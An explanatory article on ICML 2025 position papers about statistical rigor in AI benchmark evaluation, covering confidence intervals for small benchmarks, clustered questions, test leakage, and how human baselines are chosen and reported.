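# ICML 2025 position papers on statistical rigor in AI evaluation

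## The three papers and the errors a test score can contain

Researchers and companies judge AI models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks (items). A score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. People use these scores to choose between models, track progress from year to year, and decide whether a system matches human experts. In July 2025, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver, three groups of researchers published papers in which they argued that the scores are less reliable than they look. One group wants different error bars on small benchmarks, another wants careful, openly reported measurements of how people do on the same tests, and the third wants to move much of evaluation from fixed benchmarks to competitions.

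### Position papers at ICML

All three are position papers, which ICML treats separately from ordinary research papers. In its 2025 call, ICML asked for papers that argue for a view about what the field should do, rather than report advances already made. The title must begin with "Position:" and state the view, and the main body must include an "Alternative Views" section that answers at least one opposing position that is not a straw man. Reviewers look for a compelling argument that deserves more attention, but they need not agree with it, so acceptance is not an endorsement of a paper's view. Each paper's experiments and examples still have to support its claims.

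In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) announced the position paper track as new for the 2024 conference, and ICML kept it for 2026 with the same rule about opposing views. ICML (2025) counted 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers. *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), the listing in the computer-science bibliography dblp, shows 12 of the 73 as talks ("orals"), 12 as spotlight posters and the rest as ordinary posters.

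*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) was given one of the 12 talks. ("GenAI" is generative AI: models that produce text, images or code.) All eleven authors did the work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts AI competitions, so they are recommending something their employer runs, which they disclose. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) received a spotlight. Its three authors, at the universities of Bristol and Oxford, criticize the usual error bar on tests of large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, by Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and seven colleagues, also received a spotlight.

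### How a score comes about, and how it can mislead

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models, and splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the stored one. The evaluator runs the model on every item, marks each answer 1 or 0, and takes the average. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part. Other metrics give partial credit, or leave the marking to people or to another language model.

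An average of this kind measures how one model did on one list of questions. Few readers care about the list itself. They take the average as evidence about how the model would do on other questions, how it compares with people, or whether it has some general ability, and each of these inferences can be wrong.

The questions in a test are a sample from a much larger pool that its builders could have used. A model able to answer 70% of the pool may get 66% or 74% on a short test purely by chance. This is called sampling error, and it is the subject of Bowyer and colleagues' paper. Standard formulas estimate its size, but the simplest ones assume that questions are drawn independently and at random, which benchmark builders seldom do. Bean and colleagues found that 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used only data that was readily available, and a further 27.0%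 did so in part. To show the harm in using such data, they give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles large numbers. An error bar would not reveal this problem, because a larger sample of the same kind of question would have it too.

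A claim that a model has passed human level needs a human baseline, which is a human score to compare with. The comparison is unfair if the people lacked the relevant skill, had little reason to try, or worked under a different time limit from the model. Wei and colleagues address this problem. Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline. The reviewers checked only whether a paper presented one, so the figure doesn't show how many of the baselines were good.

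Sculley and colleagues consider leakage the most important pitfall in evaluation, and they base their case for competitions mainly on it. They define it as any flaw in the construction of test data that lets a model "cheat" by using information it should not have. Contamination is the form of leakage in which test items appear in a model's training data, so that a correct answer may reflect memory rather than skill. Developers train language models on so much text that it is hard to know whether it includes a given test item. Reusing items from earlier benchmarks adds to the problem, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did so for at least some of their items.

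Even a test with thousands of items, a fair human baseline and no leaks can fail to measure the ability it is supposed to test. None of the three papers solves this problem. Sculley and colleagues come closest by listing the link between competition results and real-world performance as a topic for future study. Two other papers in the same track address the problem directly.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) examined MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test captures the concept it is meant to measure. They matched each question to ten real patient cases from a large academic hospital, in which the physician's assessment and plan mentioned the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered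 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam, at 54%, but higher on the cases, at 48%. When GPT-4 got an exam question right, its accuracy on the matching cases was 29%, barely above its overall 28%. The drop has several possible causes. The exam offers answer choices and a patient's chart does not, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and Alaa and colleagues concede that matching on a drug or diagnosis may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about which model knew more medicine, but better evidence that the exam score was a poor guide to performance on the hospital task.

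Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, look for the error earlier, in the choice of what to measure. Social scientists have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy or ideology, and they distinguish the broad idea, its explicit definition, the measuring instrument and the resulting numbers. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to jump from the broad idea straight to the instrument. The benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both serve as tests of mathematical reasoning, but the builders of MATH had "problem-solving abilities" in mind and those of FrontierMath had possible contributions to research. Without a written definition, it is hard to argue about whether either test succeeds. The paper proposes a procedure but reports no new measurements, which later work has begun to supply. *What AI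 Benchmarks Actually Measure*, from September 2026, checks whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree across tests of the same ability and diverge across tests of different ones.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Of these faults, sampling error is the one with a ready-made formula. Suppose a model would answer a share θ of the whole pool correctly. A test of N items drawn at random gives an observed share p, which will be near θ but rarely equal to it. Each mark is a 1 or a 0 and has variance θ(1−θ), so the average of N independent marks has variance θ(1−θ)/N. Nobody knows θ, so the evaluator puts p in its place and takes the square root:

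standard error = √(p(1−p)/N)

The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the scores an evaluator would get by repeatedly drawing new sets of N items.

To turn it into a range, most people use the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title). According to the theorem, the average of a large number of independent draws from the same source follows a bell curve, approximately, even if the single draws look nothing like one. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the usual 95% interval for a share of correct answers:

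p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/N)

Statisticians also call this CLT interval the Wald interval. For a model that gets 700 questions right out of 1,000, p is 0.7 and p(1−p) is 0.21. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.8 points. The interval is 70% ± 2.8 points, or 67.2% to 72.8%. Since N is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions and the same 70% score, the margin grows to 9 points.

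The range from 67.2% to 72.8% is a 95% confidence interval. If evaluators drew many new tests from the same pool and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value, θ. This does not mean that θ has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval. The share of intervals that actually contain θ is called the coverage. If a method's coverage is 85% instead of the intended 95%, its error bars are too narrow. Nobody can detect this from a single benchmark result, because θ is unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues check coverage on simulated tests for which they set θ themselves. They find that the CLT interval's coverage is too low when the test is small.

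Even where the formula works well, the uncertainty it gives can be larger than the gap between two models in a ranking. Suppose another model gets 720 right on a different set of 1,000 questions from the same pool. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2 points. The second model's lead is 2 points ± 4, a range that includes zero, so the results don't establish which model is better. If both models answer the same questions, calculating from the question-by-question differences usually gives a narrower range, because hard questions tend to lower both scores.

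The interval covers only sampling error, so the formula would still give 2.8 points if the model had memorised half of those 700 answers.

### How many benchmark papers report uncertainty

In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16.0%, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". This is the usual figure, but it tends to be cited loosely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites it as the share of benchmark papers that "report any statistics", which is too broad, because an average is a statistic and practically every benchmark paper reports one. The press release from the reviewers' own institute, Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), is closer, with "used statistical methods when comparing model performance".

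The 445 papers each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models did on it. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. The figure therefore describes people who build benchmarks and publish them at academic conferences. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own and the scores that developers announce with each new model.

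It also doesn't show whether the 71 or so papers chose a suitable method, or even whether their error bars measure sampling error. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and, under statistical methods, credit it for reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. Those standard deviations measure how much results vary between runs on the same questions, not how much they would vary with a different sample of questions. The share of papers with an error bar for sampling error is probably below 16%.

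The 16% figure is also imprecise. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is moderate at best, so the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. But a great many papers would have to be miscoded for the practice to be common.

The review stops at 2024, but there has been little sign of a turnaround since. In September 2026, Arawjo still described statistics as an afterthought in AI evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, have started asking evaluators, in proposed guidelines, to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. Arawjo complains that such calls often leave the choice of method to the evaluator, and that the concrete advice available tends to assume a large benchmark.

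## Error bars on small benchmarks

Many benchmarks for current models are small because good questions have become expensive to produce. CUAD, a benchmark on understanding contracts, has 510 documents. Law students labelled them and experienced attorneys reviewed the labels, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues also list MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and AIME, with 15 problems. Large benchmarks often consist of much smaller subtasks, each of which needs its own error bar. On tests of this size, the CLT interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be noticeably inaccurate.

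### Nineteen right out of twenty

Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 questions right. Its score is 95%, and the CLT interval runs from 85% to 105%, which goes above the maximum possible score. If the model gets all 20 right, p(1−p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Taken literally, that would imply the model is certain to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues show both problems in real results from a 20-question LangChain tool-use test and the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II.

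The problem is using the observed share p in place of the unknown true share θ. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 20 questions right 36% of the time. The interval is then the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy, so a "95%" interval covers it at most 64% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It gives each candidate θ the standard error which that θ would produce, √(θ(1−θ)/N), and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from p. The two limits solve the quadratic equation (p−θ)² = z²θ(1−θ)/N, with z = 1.96:

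(p + z²/2N ± z·√(p(1−p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

For 19 correct answers out of 20, the formula gives an interval of 76% to 99%. The interval's centre is 88%, below the score of 95%, because the formula pulls extreme scores towards 50%.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution for θ before any results are in. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), under which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

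Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. With 19 right, the posterior is Beta(20,2) and the interval is again 76% to 99%. With all 20 right, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both start at 84%. For the model with a true accuracy of 95%, either one contains the true value on 92% of tests, which is still short of 95%. Both take a line or two of Python.

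Current models do score in this range. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and scores refer to the private ones unless stated otherwise. Solving 40 of the 41 private problems gives 97.6%, which rounds to the reported 98%. The CLT interval for this score is 93% to 102%, and the Wilson interval is 87% to 99.6%. The CLT interval's upper limit is impossible, but its lower limit could mislead someone, because it implies that the model might fail on up to 7% of similar problems, while the Wilson interval implies up to 13%.

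### Coverage in simulated tests

An evaluator could remove the impossible limits by cutting the CLT interval off at 100%, so Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100). At N = 100, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was even lower on the smaller tests.

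Bootstrap intervals also contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap resamples the observed results with replacement (10,000 times here), recomputes the score for each sample, and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores. If all 20 observed answers are right, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has zero width. Coverage stayed close to 95% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals.

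This simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average, so the good result shows little more than that the code works. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues also ran tests that kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%. With little data, the mismatch tended to make the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as N grew. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the CLT intervals.

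The Wilson interval uses no prior and also did well, so the case against the CLT interval doesn't depend on this reply. The size of the CLT interval's shortfall varies with the accuracies a simulation includes, though, because the formula works worst near 0 and 100%.

Arawjo has since run independent simulations on synthetic and real data. The synthetic tests used twelve true pass rates between 2% and 98%, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. For the real data, Arawjo drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for right-or-wrong questions.

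| Questions | CLT, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | CLT, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

In the worst synthetic case, the interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true value 17% of the time, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval. The bootstrap did about as badly as the CLT interval on the synthetic data, and Arawjo advises against using it on benchmarks with fewer than 100 questions.

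The CLT interval performs better on the real data. With 100 independent questions and mid-range scores, its coverage is very close to the nominal level, so the "few hundred" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper looks too cautious for that case. Their warning holds with 15 or 30 questions, or with scores near the floor or ceiling.

### The case for the usual formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the best-known case for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen pool and recommends printing the standard error in brackets under every score. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases because the CLT applies to any test with finite variance and many questions.

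Miller assumes a large test, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT interval for tests with thousands of items. They differ over medium-sized tests. Bowyer and colleagues refuse to name a number of questions at which the formula becomes safe, because it depends too much on the case. They recommend using the alternatives for tests of every size, since these are about as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests.

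One of Miller's own examples uses invented models and HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, few enough to fall under the warning. The choice between CLT and Wilson intervals hardly matters there. For a model with 137 right answers (83.5%), the CLT interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. Standard errors are also practical because if two developers each publish one with their score, a reader can test the difference between their models without seeing the answers, even if each developer used a different random subset of the questions.

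The Wilson interval seems the best default for a single score. It takes no extra effort, and nobody has to decide whether a test is large enough.

### Questions that share a source

All the formulas so far assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests:

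SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/N²)·Σ(yᵢ − p)(yⱼ − p))

Here y is the score on a question, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same source, counting each pair in both orders. If questions from one source tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error bar grows. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in many languages, and grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

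Bowyer and colleagues find that this correction also falls short on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy, varying around the overall one, reached the right coverage. But they generated these simulated results from the same model that the method assumes. Their prior-mismatch tests changed the overall accuracy, but even when they held it at a fixed value, they still drew the spread between clusters from the assumed distribution. They also did not test existing small-sample corrections for clustered errors. The evidence for the Bayesian method is therefore weaker for clustered questions than for independent ones.

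Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real answers. Qiu had a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its grade-school mathematics templates. Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems from the results in each of four ways, changing only the number of templates and keeping the mix of difficulty the same.

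| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula does not account for where the questions come from. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success between problems, so once a model has tried one variant, the next adds little information. Under the design effect formula from survey statistics, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten variants per template, so 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much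 information as 13 independent ones. Switching to the Wilson formula would not help, since at N = 100 its interval is nearly as wide as the CLT interval, so an evaluator with clustered questions has more to gain from counting the sources.

The effect is sometimes smaller. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and for a typical system the repositories explain only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random from all 500 raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. When all 40 came from one repository, confidence interval coverage fell from 95% to 83%.

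A test with very few sources contains almost no information about how much sources differ. When Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, its coverage was 85% with ten templates and zero with a single repository. A Bayesian model would have to take the missing information from its prior. Qiu takes it from other data, either the same model's answers to problems derived from 15 other questions or the public results of ten earlier SWE-bench systems. He then widens the ordinary interval by the design-effect factor, which restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. The method requires comparable earlier results, and the mathematics figures come from one small model.

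### Two models on the same questions

Miller, too, recommends working from the question-by-question differences when two models answer the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with correlated results and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had too little coverage on small tests. Their own method estimates the two accuracies and the correlation together. It also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which a confidence interval cannot give. The advantage is smallest when the two models are equally good and the main worry is a false alarm. The CLT and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage in that case in their tests with fixed accuracies.

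Arawjo recommends a simpler method, which Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. The Bonett-Price interval is the CLT interval for the difference, computed after adding two imaginary questions, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does. The added questions keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when the models agree on everything. Arawjo reports that the Bonett-Price interval does better than Bowyer and colleagues' paired method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and is much faster to compute.

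Worst-case coverage was slightly higher for Bonett-Price (91.7%) than for the table's one paired Bayesian method (89.0%), which is evidently theirs. Each case rests on 300 simulated tests, so chance could account for the gap. The false-positive rates were 1.2% and 2.3% respectively, well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences more often, in 24% of cases against 20%. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Bonett-Price is a good default because it is simple, but these figures don't show that the Bayesian method is unsafe on small tests.

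### Scores that are not simple averages

Some metrics are not averages of marks, so the usual formula doesn't apply to them directly. The F1 score, common in search and classification, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are flagged), or 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall). Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform prior on the probabilities of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives), draw samples from the posterior and compute F1 for each. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true F1 about as often as intended, while bootstrap intervals again contained it too rarely. However, the simulated data again came from the prior that the method assumes.

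Another such metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. Bowyer and colleagues only sketch a Bayesian treatment of it. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing it in *Don't Pass@k*. They run the model several times on each question, put a uniform prior on its success rate for that question, and report the average of the posterior means with a credible interval. The method also handles partial credit. In tests on problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, its ranking of eleven models settled after an average of about 44 runs on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. Both methods were judged against the new method's own ranking after 80 runs, which favors it, but simulations with known success rates showed the same pattern. With a uniform prior, the method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does,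 so the gain in ranking does not come from Bayesian statistics.

The credible interval of Hariri and colleagues also differs from the intervals above in that it covers only the randomness in the model's answers. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to this randomness and a part due to the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first part. In Miller's example, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to every question cuts the total variance by a third, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. With enough runs, the credible interval shrinks towards zero even on a test of 30 questions, so it does not show how the model would do on 30 new ones.

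### What official guidance recommends

One of NIST's two recent documents on benchmarks names a statistical method. The first document, the draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026, asks for confidence intervals. According to Arawjo, it recommends no method for small samples.

The other document, a research report that NIST announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, proposes generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate both how difficult each question is and how well each language model does. NIST tried these regressions in simulations and on 22 language models with three popular benchmarks, and found that they quantify uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression. They are a poor fit for a 20-question test. As Arawjo points out, NIST acknowledges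 in the report that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, meaning one that works without a prior.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which ten governments, including the European Union, publish joint advice. It explains that the number of items in a benchmark affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and that evaluators can calculate power before choosing a benchmark. It does not cover how to interpret results.

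## Comparing models with people

An error bar shows how precisely a test has measured a model, but not whether the model is as good as a person. Judging that requires a human baseline, which has its own sampling error. Wei and colleagues argue, as their title puts it, that human baselines need rigor and transparency, and they offer recommendations and a reporting checklist. This summary of their paper relies on later works that cite it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites it for the complaints that developers claim a model is above the human average without defining the humans, and that many baselines use too few people.

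### Who takes the test

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a biology test correctly, while members of the public average 35% and working biologists 72%. The model leads the public by 45 points and the biologists by 8. If a report mentions only "humans", readers can't tell which group the model was compared with.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities.) This comparison could reveal a weakness that most adults don't have, but it could not show that a system matches specialists. So far the paper offers only hypothetical profiles, not measurements.

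Another option is crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) had crowdworkers with job experience decide what to do in 1,200 business dilemmas, and added dummy questions to catch anyone who wasn't reading. They concede that finance experts or senior managers might decide differently.

Tests of advanced or dangerous skills usually call for experts, but "expert" can mean a wide range of people. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three molecular biology tasks and hired biologists for comparison. They checked résumés for a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming. But they note that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would score differently.

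*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for predicting the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The study matched human participants to questions by field, but only loosely. About three quarters of the participants hold doctorates, but the paper's table lists zoology among the specialities of those assigned to quantum physics, and digital technology in education among the specialities of those assigned to organic chemistry. The experts scored 20%, and true specialists might do better.

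### How many people

In the invented example, suppose the test has 100 questions and the 72% comes from five biologists, whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the model's score is 4.0 points. For the experts it is 12/√5, or 5.4 points, because five people are a small sample of all the biologists who could have taken the test. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the lead is

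√(4.0² + 5.4²) = 6.7 points

and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 13 points. The model's 8-point lead is well inside it. In fact the margin should be wider, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier when the evaluator has only five people from whom to estimate the spread. The usual correction, Student's t distribution, gives 2.78 for five people, which makes the experts' part of the margin 15 points on its own. Thousands of extra questions would shrink the model's error but do little about the experts'.

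McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, recommend choosing the number of participants with a power calculation. In one example, an evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point lead would need about 400 questions and 35 experts.

Real baselines are often smaller, which matters less when the gap between models and people is large. Liu and colleagues scored between 9 and 13 experts per task. In programming a laboratory robot, nine experts averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.09, while two models scored 1.00 in every run. The gap is much smaller in SciPredict, where the best model scored 26% and the experts about 20%. The published scores by field are consistent with one expert answer for each of the 405 questions. In that case, the margin of error on the best model's 6-point lead would also be about 6 points, without accounting for answers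 that came from the same person.

### Average, percentile or best

The best score in a group tends to rise with the group's size. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. The invented model's score of 80% is therefore higher than the average biologist's (72%), about the same as the best of two (79%) and lower than the best of five (86%).

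In ABC-Bench, for example, one task is to design DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, more than twice the experts' mean of 0.33, but this put it at only the 58th percentile of the 12 experts. Another model scored 0.76 and was at the 92nd percentile. The published mean, standard error and percentiles are consistent with seven experts scoring about zero, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. If so, the median expert scored about zero, and a model could at most tie with the best expert. Liu and colleagues' main result is that every model outperformed the median expert, but on this task almost any score would then be enough to do that.

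*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with the best human expert on eight AI research tasks. In each task, a model or a person designs experiments and interprets the results while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is how much less compute a model needs than the best expert to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

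The comparison favors the people, because each model's result is an average over six runs per task, while the human result is the best attempt by two or three experts. That makes the model's lead more convincing. But the best of so few experts is not a high standard, and the human result would probably improve if more people tried. The interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for the chance assignment of experts to tasks. TasteVal is good evidence that a model can beat a few capable researchers at designing experiments for a given problem, but it does not test whether the model can choose a problem worth solving.

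Burnell and colleagues prefer percentiles, the share of people the system outperforms. They point out that the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is difficult to quantify. Extreme percentiles have a similar weakness, because in a group of 100 people a claim to the 99th percentile depends on the top one or two.

### Time, tools and pay

People can score below their true ability if they are rushed, poorly equipped or poorly motivated. A low human score makes the model look better than it is and, in a test of dangerous capabilities, can also make the risk look greater.

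To get good work from their experts, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts and the models had the same coding agent, 40 hours of computing on one processor and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Liu and colleagues gave experts five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished with reasonable effort. They banned AI help and checked for it by taking screenshots and comparing submissions with answers from AI models. They suspect their experts could have done better. Each task required code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software, and several submissions contained programming errors. This could explain seven scores of about zero on a widely used laboratory technique. ABC-Bench is therefore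 strong evidence that AI agents can do these tasks in code, but weak evidence that they design DNA better than biologists using their normal tools.

"Equal conditions" can mean equal computing or equal money. TasteVal equalized computing, but a human run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. If spending had been equal instead, the model could have made about 30 attempts for each human one, and its lead would probably have been larger.

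### Which questions

In SciPredict, the experts got 26% of the physics questions right, 23% of the biology questions and 9% of the chemistry questions. Half the benchmark is biology. A version with more chemistry would have compared the models with a lower expert score, although many of the models also did worse in chemistry.

The experts were good at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated an outcome. People and models had similar overall scores, but this difference would be more useful to a laboratory deciding which predictions to trust.

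Evaluators sometimes give people a shortened test to save money. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, warn that this can make the results less comparable. Scores also depend on the question format. On a virology test, OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. When they had to find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Comparing a model's score on the easier version with people's scores on the harder one would overstate how well the model does relative to people.

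### What developers should report

The STREAM standard covers model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard grades the reporting, not the quality of the test itself, and sets a minimum and a higher level for full credit on each criterion. These are the criteria for baselines:

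| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Human scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for the chosen summary, and differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
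| No baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

Developers should include the details of a human baseline in the model report, even if someone else measured it. This would keep them from referring vaguely to "expert performance" in another paper.

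Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the full 28-criterion standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For more than two thirds of the criteria, at least one report complied in part or in full, but coverage of individual tests was less complete. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

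The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That is more worrying than a modest improvement on earlier models. However, the virology comparison is not fair, because the experts took the harder version of the test and Gemini took the easier one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, as STREAM would require.

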